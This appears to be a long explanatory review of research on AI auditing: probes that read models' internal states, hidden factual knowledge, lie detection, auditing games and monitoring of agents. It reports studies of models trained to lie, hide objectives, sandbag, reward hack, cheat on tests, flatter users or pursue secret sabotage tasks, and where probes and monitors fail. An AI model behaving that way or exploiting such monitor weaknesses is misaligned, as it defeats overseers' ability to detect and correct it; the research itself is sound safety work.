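Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 6 pairs. By answer probability, "Canberra" ranks above all three wrong answers and "The city of Canberra" ranks above none, so K = 3/6 = 0.50. Length normalisation moves the longer answer above Melbourne and Perth, which raises K to 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its K is 1.

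The hidden knowledge is therefore 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, or 20% of the best external K. Researchers who tried only the plain answer probability would have reported a gap of 100%, so the size of the gap depends on how hard they looked for a good external score. All three methods put "Canberra" first, so a user who takes the top answer would not notice the gap.

### The experiment

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. They used four relations: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. Questions about these relations have one correct answer that is hard to guess, whereas a question about a capital has only about 200 possible answers. The test sets contained about 1,700 questions for each of three instruction-trained models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

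Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 1,000 more times with random sampling. For 64% of the questions, the dataset's own answer didn't appear among the results, so the researchers added it. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, labeled every answer as correct or incorrect. From a manual check of 1,080 answers, Gekhman and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of these labels were right. High overall accuracy was easy to reach because about 60 out of 61 answers were wrong. For the manufacturer questions, about one in eleven of the answers labeled correct was actually incorrect.

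The probe's training set contained 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. It included only questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Otherwise, most correct answers would have come from questions the model could handle and most incorrect ones from questions it couldn't, and the probe might have learned to distinguish easy questions from hard ones instead of correct answers from incorrect ones.

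In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher K than any external score, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative lead over the best external score was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. A smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with fewer candidate answers per question, gave a lead of 12.5%. For example, a 40% lead over an external K of 0.50 would mean a K of 0.70 for the probe.

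### Why Llama's gap is small

The fourfold difference between Llama and Gemma is consistent with side-by-side comparisons of probe accuracy, which found no strong effect of model family. The gap measures how far the probe outperforms the model's outputs, so it can be small because the probe does badly or because the outputs do well. Llama's gap is small because its outputs do well. P(True) was the best external score for every model and relation, and on Llama it came much closer to the probe than the other two external scores did. Asking Llama about its own answers therefore gives an outsider most of what the probe would, even though the probabilities with which Llama produces those answers are much less informative.

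Gemma's large gap could partly reflect the opposite problem. Gemma has no separate slot for general instructions (a system prompt), so for P(True) Gekhman and colleagues joined the two parts of the prompt they used for the other models. They also tried a joined prompt for getting answers from Gemma, but it didn't work well enough, so they wrote a new one. They don't report doing the same for P(True). If the joined prompt suited Gemma badly there too, part of the 57% gap comes from the prompt, and a better prompt would shrink it.

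Gekhman and colleagues leave open whether training data, training methods or architecture explains the difference. They tested only one model from each family, so they also can't show that another Llama model would have a small gap.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

For 56% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 random draws. The researchers then added the correct answer and scored it with the others. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones, although the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

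Luck can explain few of these cases. The spouse questions alone yielded about 315,000 candidate answers across the three models, or more than 200 per question, so a random order would rank the correct answer first only about once in 200 tries on a typical question. Gekhman and colleagues describe the model as knowing the answer "perfectly" in these cases, which is a strong word because the correct answer only had to rank above the few hundred candidates the model had produced.

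One of their real examples shows how far the scores can diverge. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma's scores for six candidates were:

| Answer | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
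| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses", and about three-quarters of its samples were "BMW". P(True) does better but gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score. Because a tie counts as a failure, P(True) gets 5/8 instead of the 5.5/8 it would get under AUROC. A probe rarely produces ties, so if P(True) often does, this rule slightly favours the probe.

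The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all six scores are below 0.5, so a monitor with that threshold would reject both correct answers. K compares several answers to the same question, while a monitor has to judge each answer on its own. A large gap in K therefore doesn't guarantee a better monitor.

It doesn't guarantee much better answers either. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by using different scores to choose among the sampled answers. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

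| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, correct answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Any correct answer among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least over greedy decoding, one percentage point, while Llama has the smallest gap and gains 3.3 points. This can happen because K counts every pair, including those with alternative phrasings of the correct answer, while selection depends only on which answer scores highest. The last row shows that Gemma produced a correct answer for about half of the questions, and the probe picked it in fewer than half of those cases. The paper doesn't report results for selection by P(True), the strongest external score, so it's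 unclear how much of the gain requires the internal states.

### Whether the probe reads knowledge or learns the task

The probe had about 4,000 adjustable weights, fitted to 4,000 labelled answers. Gekhman and colleagues state that they used the training and development sets only for the probe, so the external scores were not fitted to any labelled answers. P(True) relied on a single short prompt, which didn't explain, for instance, whether "Volvo" is an acceptable answer when the database lists "Volvo Buses". The probe could learn such conventions from the labels. The 40% therefore reflects both information that is in the internal states but missing from the outputs and the benefit of training on labelled answers.

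The most serious form of this worry is that the probe learned the facts themselves. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that also appeared in the test set. For relations such as marriage, where both sides are people, they also removed cases in which the same person appeared on the other side of a test question. To check whether the remaining text still contained useful facts, they ran a test with Qwen3-32B in which they trained classifiers on the text of the same questions and answers, represented either by weighted word counts or by the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer. These classifiers labelled at least 95% of the training answers correctly but only 49% to 51% of the test answers, where guessing gives 50%. The probe reached 64% on the test answers. In this check, the training text evidently didn't contain facts that helped with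 the test questions.

The probe detects more than how likely an answer is. Likelihood alone could have separated the training answers, because the correct ones came from greedy decoding and the incorrect ones from sampling at a high temperature, which produces stranger text. But in the 9% of cases, the correct answers were so untypical that the model never generated them, and the probe still ranked them first.

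*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) raises a related doubt about probes in general, stating in its subtitle that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If a probe detected only that a question had triggered recall of stored knowledge, it could predict which questions a model would get right without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such a probe would do well in many hallucination benchmarks but badly on K, which compares answers to the same question. The doubt would still apply to *Inside-Out* if recall differs between the candidate answers, for example because "Volvo Buses" is associated with the B58 more strongly than "Stellantis" is. Whether such an association counts as knowledge of the fact is partly a matter of definition.

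Gekhman and colleagues' general reply is that one internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, which was their aim. They are right about half of that claim, that the knowledge is in the model. A probe can learn from labels where to look in the internal state, but it can't learn from them who makes a bus that never appears in training, so that information has to come from the model.

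The other half of the claim is that the outputs lack the information, and here the reply is weaker. By their own definition, the probe must beat every possible external score, including trained ones, and they tested three untrained ones. They could have fitted a small classifier to the three external scores together, used the labels to choose among several wordings of P(True), or put some labelled examples in the prompt. Each of these would still use only outputs. Simply recalibrating P(True) wouldn't help, because K, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Until someone runs the trained comparison, the 40% is best read as the lead of a trained probe over untrained outputs. (A better probe could also widen the lead, so it isn't a strict upper limit.)

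### A challenge from later models

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, although on a different kind of task. Models read the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped nouns.

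The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, output YES all 1,200 times, so its text didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The model outputs YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was always above zero here, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Counting an answer as YES only when the margin exceeded 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers set this threshold on some argument structures and tested it on others.

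| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the untrained margin shrinks from about 0.08 on the smallest model to about 0.01 on the larger two. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The smallest model's judgement is hidden from users who see only text, but most of it is available to users who see log-probabilities.

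This conclusion goes too far as a criticism of *Inside-Out*. The misplaced threshold explains why the smallest model's replies were useless, but it can't explain the gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K doesn't depend on a threshold. Only the comparison between the margin and the probe is relevant to those gaps, and it comes from a setting where the prompt contains everything the model needs. The questions in *Inside-Out* depend on facts stored in the weights, most of which the models can't produce.

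One of Villuri and colleagues' experiments suggests that this difference matters. They described an ant's moves on a grid to the 0.6B model and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. On long paths, neither the margin (0.54) nor the probe (0.58) did much better than guessing. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The probe's lead of about 0.12 is larger than any in the logic task. Internal states may add most when a model has partly worked out a correct answer or partly remembers a fact. That would fit the results of *Inside-Out*, where the models answered about a fifth of the questions correctly, but two studies with such different tasks can't establish it.

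Villuri and colleagues also tried to improve the outputs with labelled examples, which is close to the comparison missing from *Inside-Out*. Four worked examples in the prompt raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 50% to about 82%, almost entirely by shifting the margin downwards. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. If the same held for P(True), examples in the prompt would do little to close the gap in K. Letting the model write out its reasoning first raised its accuracy to 90.2%, level with the probe's 89.8%. Some of what a probe finds in the internal states may therefore also appear in the outputs if the model can do more computation before answering.

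The most direct problem that Villuri and colleagues raise for *Inside-Out* is its use of letters in P(True). When they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's margin fell to 0.03 in one order of the options. The model still separated the conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to them. *Inside-Out* used "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. The effect can't have been this severe there, because P(True) was the best external score throughout. But a milder confusion would lower P(True) and widen the gap between internal and external scores, possibly by different amounts in different models. Repeating the measurement with "yes" and "no" would be an easy way to test this.

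Text alone can also be a stronger baseline than it seems. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes did. For the 4B model under strict marking, the text features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probes. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text. *Inside-Out* is less affected by this problem because its text-only classifiers scored no better than guessing, but many studies of models' own answers lack such a check.

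*Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses other models as the baseline, testing whether a model's internal states predict its correctness better than external models can. Models tend to get the same questions right, so an external model can often predict correctness too, which may hide any advantage of the model's own states. On questions where the models disagreed, those states had a statistically significant advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge in all the models tested. The result supports Gekhman and colleagues' view that some information about correctness is particular to the model, but the amount is small enough that a second model could replace much of what a probe on the first one provides.

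## Experiments that vary how much an auditor can see

Researchers have tested how much white-box access helps by giving auditors different amounts of it and comparing the results. The auditor may be a small classifier, an AI agent or a team of people. Access to internal states helps a lot when the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. It helps much less when either is missing, and sometimes it makes the results worse.

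### Access, data and compute

Auditors can lack access to a model, as when the outside investigators of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face could not query the main model involved. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) argue that the debate over audits has concentrated on access and neglected two other limits, data and computing power. They varied all three in experiments where the auditor is a small neural network trained to answer the audit question from the information it receives. At the lowest level of access, the network receives only the model's output. Higher levels add scores or log-probabilities, then hidden layers, one at a time from the output inward. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of adjustable weights in the auditing network. For every combination, they trained and scored the network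 64 times with different random draws.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error of the larger auditing networks by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger network instead of a smaller one reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs needs little other information to estimate it.

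In another task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect the substitution. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Averaged over the data and compute settings, AUROC rose by 0.08 with the raw score behind the prediction, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer, hardly at all with the middle one, and by 0.05 with the first. The first hidden layer is closest to the input and probably keeps traces of what the model processed. These classifiers had only five inputs and three hidden layers, so the exact figures don't carry over to language models, but the results show that access that is nearly worthless for one audit question can be indispensable for another.

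### Lie detection in four language models

For their third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of honest and dishonest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues gathered from open-weight models. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

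Each of the four models had between 5,010 and 5,432 transcripts, covering about 450 statements. Goyal and colleagues ran every transcript through the model that had produced it and recorded the log-probabilities and hidden states of the reply. They tested on statements that did not appear in training. The table gives the average AUROC for each level of access, with 3,000 training transcripts and about 2,000 adjustable weights.

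| Model | Reply text | + log-probabilities | + one hidden layer | + five more layers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1 24B | 0.777 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.984 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.832 | 0.859 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.866 | 0.899 | 0.977 | 0.986 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.914 | 0.923 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.08 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hidden layer the auditor sees, at 97% of total depth. Averaged over models and amounts of data, this layer adds 0.13 AUROC, while each further layer adds 0.01 or less. With the largest auditing network, the first layer adds about 0.20 when there are 100 transcripts but only 0.08 when there are 3,000. Compute matters little, since making the network 25 times larger adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

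The other five layers may contain just as much information about lying as the first one added. Goyal and colleagues always added layers from the output inward, so an earlier layer is credited only with information that the later ones did not provide. In the opposite order, the layer at 20% of depth would have been added first and credited with any information it shares with later layers.

Mistral seems to be an exception, since its score rises by a further 0.03 with the extra layers, but this is probably an effect of the method. To keep the auditing networks small, the researchers compressed each hidden state to 256 numbers, from 5,120 in Mistral's case. A logistic regression on Mistral's uncompressed states scored 0.994 with a single layer and 0.997 with all six. An auditor who can read one full hidden state therefore has little reason to ask for the others, at least for this kind of lie.

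Two features of the design favour the hidden layers. First, the text-only auditor is weak. It receives a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, and has no knowledge of the world. It can't check a reply that says Bishkek is a type of food, so it presumably relies on differences in wording between honest and dishonest replies. A real auditor could ask another language model whether the reply is true. Every lie in this task is a wrong answer to an easy factual question, so that would probably catch most of them without access to internal states.

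The system prompt also gives the hidden layers an advantage. The text-only auditor never sees it, but the hidden states come from a run that included it, so they may carry traces of the instruction to deceive. A probe could then detect the instruction instead of the lie. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The models that auditors worry about would not be given such an instruction, so the 0.13 could easily be too high for a real audit.

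### Trading transcripts for access

Goyal and colleagues present many of their results as level curves, which work like contour lines on a map. Each curve connects combinations of resources that give the same AUROC. If a curve joins a point with much data and little access to one with little data and much access, an auditor can replace one resource with the other.

The following figures are for the largest auditing network, with about 30,000 weights per level of access.

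| Transcripts | Mistral, log-probabilities | Mistral, one hidden layer | Qwen, log-probabilities | Qwen, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.701 | 0.983 |
| 180 | 0.753 | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.987 |
| 1,000 | 0.856 | 0.948 | 0.843 | 0.995 |
| 3,000 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

Suppose an auditor of Mistral needs an AUROC of 0.88. This takes 3,000 transcripts with log-probabilities alone (0.883), but only 180 with one hidden layer (0.884), a factor of about 17. For an AUROC of about 0.85, the auditor needs 1,000 transcripts without the layer or 100 with it, a factor of 10. Making up for the missing layer therefore takes proportionally more data as the target AUROC rises.

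For Qwen, extra transcripts don't make up for having no access to a hidden layer. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer scores 0.884, far below the 0.983 reached with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer. Averaged over the four models, the score is 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer.

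If a developer refuses to show internal states but offers log-probabilities and unlimited queries, the auditor may lose nothing or a great deal, depending on the model. The experiment may somewhat understate the value of extra queries, however. The training transcripts cover only about 300 statements per model, so the last 2,000 or so transcripts mostly repeat statements from earlier ones. An auditor who used those queries to ask about new statements might learn more.

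### Whether informativeness is a family trait

Full access adds less on Gemma than on any other model in this experiment. But in Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge experiment, Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external scores, 57% compared with 14% for Llama. If some model families had more informative internal states in general, Gemma should rank similarly in both studies.

The two studies used different models (Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B) and different tasks. One task was to determine whether the model can recognise an obscure fact, the other whether it is following an instruction to lie. In both, the gain from full access depends heavily on how much the outputs reveal. In the lie-detection table, the scores with full access all fall between 0.984 and 0.997, while the scores from text alone range from 0.777 to 0.914, so ranking the models by gain exactly reverses their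 ranking by text score. Gemma gains least because its replies reveal the most, even to an auditor that only counts words. Llama's small gap in the earlier study also came from informative outputs.

On this evidence, informativeness is a property of a particular model on a particular task, not of a model family. How much access adds also depends on how well the auditor uses the outputs. Showing that informativeness is a family trait would require testing several models from each family on several tasks and finding the same order each time, which neither study does.

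### Auditing games

In all these tasks, the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden property, and others investigate the model without labelled examples and without knowing what the property is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to access, because the successful teams had the model's weights and training data while the team that failed had only an API.

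Success came with access to both the model's weights and its training data, so the result can't show whether either alone would have been enough. Training data is a separate form of access from white-box access, because a team can search it for text that describes or rewards the hidden behaviour without looking inside the model. A proper test would also need teams with only the weights and teams with only the data, with more than one team in each group, since a single team can fail for reasons unrelated to access.

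*AuditBench* helps answer half of this question, because its auditor can read internal states but never sees the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country's interests. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each condition, it could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

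The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break an internal state down into more readable features, and activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Other tools converted intermediate states into words or pushed them in a chosen direction while the model answered. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over five such tools.

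| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| From example conversations | less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

Each cell contains 14 models, so the overall average change is close to zero. This fits the summary in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) that white-box methods failed to help an auditing agent. But white-box tools clearly helped with the easiest models and did some harm with the hardest. One of the five tools, which steers the model towards honesty, reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3% and lowered the white-box average. The strongest white-box tools, activation oracles and one kind of steering, each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

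The best results came from black-box tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the target. Depending on the kind of prompt, the agent succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs. Most of this advantage came from the helper model. When the agent had to write the same kinds of prompts itself, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat. The amount of access was identical in both cases, so a tool's design can matter more than the access behind it. (These tools also need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor has to write the beginning of the model's answer or leave out the chat format. An API may not allow this even though it counts as black-box access.)

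In one case, the best white-box and black-box tools performed almost equally well. Some models argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. For one of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two black-box tools that used the helper. Evidence of the behavior was present in the model's internal states and, given enough of the right prompts, in its outputs.

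Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent can fail to use good evidence from a tool. When the agent audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have followed this clue, so the results may underestimate how much white-box tools could help a better auditor.

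Activation oracles have also done well at recovering one particular secret. The paper that introduced them, *Activation Oracles* (2025), tested them on models that had learned to hide something from the user, such as a word or the user's gender. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks. In these tasks the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* first had to work out what to ask.

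Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a human team a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The team had to say which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. It used transcripts, prompting and probes, and spent 160 person-hours, but classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes correctly identified one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

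In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, and the team identified the one it had missed. However, the team still classified only two of five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. These counts mean little with only five models and one team. Still, the ability to train the models was the most useful part of white-box access. A developer could offer training through an interface without revealing any internal states, so a rule that only gave auditors the right to read activations would not have covered it.

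### New kinds of lie

Auditors don't know in advance how a model will deceive them, so a probe is more useful if it also works on lies unlike those in its training data. Goyal and colleagues tested this by applying their auditing networks, without retraining, to three other kinds of lie from *Liars' Bench*. In one, the model lies about its own character. In the other two, the user states a harmful purpose, and the model either denies knowing an answer it knows or picks a different option from the one it picks under neutral conditions.

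With 3,000 transcripts and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. The table gives the text-only score, then the score with all six hidden layers. A dash means *Liars' Bench* has no data for that model.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False self-description | 0.725 → 0.806 | – | – | 0.654 → 0.793 |
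| Denied knowledge | 0.539 → 0.559 | 0.405 → 0.678 | 0.628 → 0.870 | – |
| Changed choice | 0.411 → 0.492 | 0.455 → 0.471 | 0.530 → 0.743 | – |

Most of the apparent difference between model families on denied knowledge disappears when only denials are scored. On the full set, Qwen's probes appear to generalise best, leading Llama's by more than 0.3 AUROC. However, the model admits to knowing the answer in some of the honest replies, so a probe can score well by separating admissions from denials. Goyal and colleagues also scored the denials alone, where the model makes the same claim whether it is honest or dishonest. Qwen's AUROC dropped to 0.624, against 0.623 for Llama and 0.689 for Mistral. The Qwen estimate is rough because only 47 of its denials were honest.

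More access can even lower the scores. On changed choices, log-probabilities alone gave 0.570 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral, and adding the hidden layers brought both below 0.5. More training data didn't help either, since the full-access average over the new kinds of lie was 0.695 with 100 training transcripts and 0.668 with 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suspect that hidden states contain so much detail that the network overfits to the lies in its training data, and that this is less likely with eight numbers summarizing the log-probabilities.

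Kretschmar and colleagues had seen similar failures when they introduced *Liars' Bench*. Existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that the transcript alone doesn't reveal. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), Kretschmar's team tested both probes and detectors based on log-probabilities, and in many settings neither did much better than guessing.

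One explanation is that there is no single signal of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B. The model processed the same true statements under instructions to be honest and instructions to be dishonest, and each probe learned to distinguish the resulting internal states. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. The pattern was the same in two models of very different sizes, from different families. Anyone who compares families with a single pair of instructions may therefore mostly be measuring which family the wording suits.

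Natarajan and colleagues then tested Gemma's probes on ten deception datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best all-round probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but they made these picks after seeing the results, which favours probes that scored well by luck. To check for this, they picked the best of 16 specialised probes on one half of a dataset and scored all of them on the other half. The same probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The advantage of specialised probes is therefore partly real, although an auditor would still need examples of the right kind of deception to know which probe to use.

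Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on examples from each of the ten datasets, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Gemma's internal states therefore evidently contain the information needed to detect most of these lies, but the direction a probe learned from other lies fails to generalise.

A model that learned to lie during training is harder to test, because it may not believe that what it says is false. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models with hidden behaviours or beliefs, such as underperforming at maths in English, and confirmed from each model's written reasoning that it was aware of what it denied. They compared four lie detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5. When the corresponding base models were prompted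 to lie, median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained-in lies, two probes and a detector based on log-probabilities fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with probes on seven of the same kinds of trained model and one of their own. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and their most flexible probe reads six layers and many tokens at once. That probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. The larger and more varied training set probably explains some of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues, but the measures also differ. Cooney and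 colleagues used balanced accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold that may not suit a new kind of lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it hadn't, which may have removed the hardest cases.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well with a method that needs only log-probabilities, so the probe's success doesn't show that white-box access was necessary. They added a question, such as whether the model had answered truthfully, and compared the log-probability of a reply that admits the lie with that of a reply that denies it. This method's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. An outsider could do the same with a closed model if its API returned the log-probabilities of replies the outsider supplies.

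### Probes and text monitors

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measures how much a probe adds when an auditor already has a language model reading the transcripts. It compares a text monitor alone with one that also receives a probe's output, and the difference in performance is the boost from white-box access. Goyal and colleagues describe this boost as weak. Parrack and colleagues also found that the probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, as Natarajan and colleagues report, so some of what a probe adds may be false alarms.

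The gain was larger when Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored AI agents using software tools to carry out a task. In some runs the agent also had a secret side task, and the monitor had to spot the steps that served it. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tests and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The probe's advantage was clearer at a low false-alarm rate, which matters when a monitor checks thousands of steps. With each detector allowed to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

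Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the text monitors in this comparison the agent's actions but not its reasoning, because they expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide to what future models are doing. Where auditors can read the reasoning and it is honest, a text monitor should do better than it did here.

The same tests also allow a comparison of model families. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested nine models, from Qwen3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3. Every probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models than on the larger ones. On the larger models, four types of probe usually scored within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where a set of simple linear probes scored 0.89 and the two types that read many layers and tokens together scored 0.98. Someone who had used only the linear probes would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3's internal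 states carry less information about sabotage than those of other large models.

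## Moving a probe from one model to another

In all the experiments so far, researchers used each probe on the model they had trained it on. For each new model, they had to collect labelled answers again and fit another probe. If a probe trained on an open-weight model also worked on other models, auditors could skip that work. It would also suggest that different models represent properties such as harm or falsehood in similar ways. Recent studies have moved probes between models with some success, but in several of them the probe may be detecting the text's topic, and all of them still require the second model's internal states.

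### Why a probe doesn't normally carry over

A probe for Llama-3.1-8B can't be applied to Qwen2.5-7B, because Qwen's internal states are shorter vectors and the product w·h is undefined. Mistral-7B has the same width and depth as Llama-3.1-8B, so a Llama probe returns a number for Mistral. But training starts from random weights, and nothing makes a given entry of the internal state hold the same information in two models trained separately.

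The toy probe from the first section, with w = (0.8, 0.5, −1.2) and b = 0.1, gave two answers, with states (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and (−1.0, 1.0, 1.5), probabilities of 0.65 and 0.12 of being false. Suppose a second model holds exactly the same information but stores it in a different order, so that (x, y, z) becomes (y, z, x). Its states for the two answers are (−1.0, 0.5, 2.0) and (1.0, 1.5, −1.0), and the same probe gives 0.05 and 0.95, so it flags the second answer instead of the first.

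### Learning a translation

One remedy is to learn how the states of one model correspond to those of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through two models, A and B, and fitted a matrix P and a vector c such that

h(A) ≈ P h(B) + c

This needs no labels, only pairs of states for the same tokens. A probe trained on A can then score B's converted states. In the toy example, P would put the three entries back in their original order, and the probe would return 0.65 and 0.12 again.

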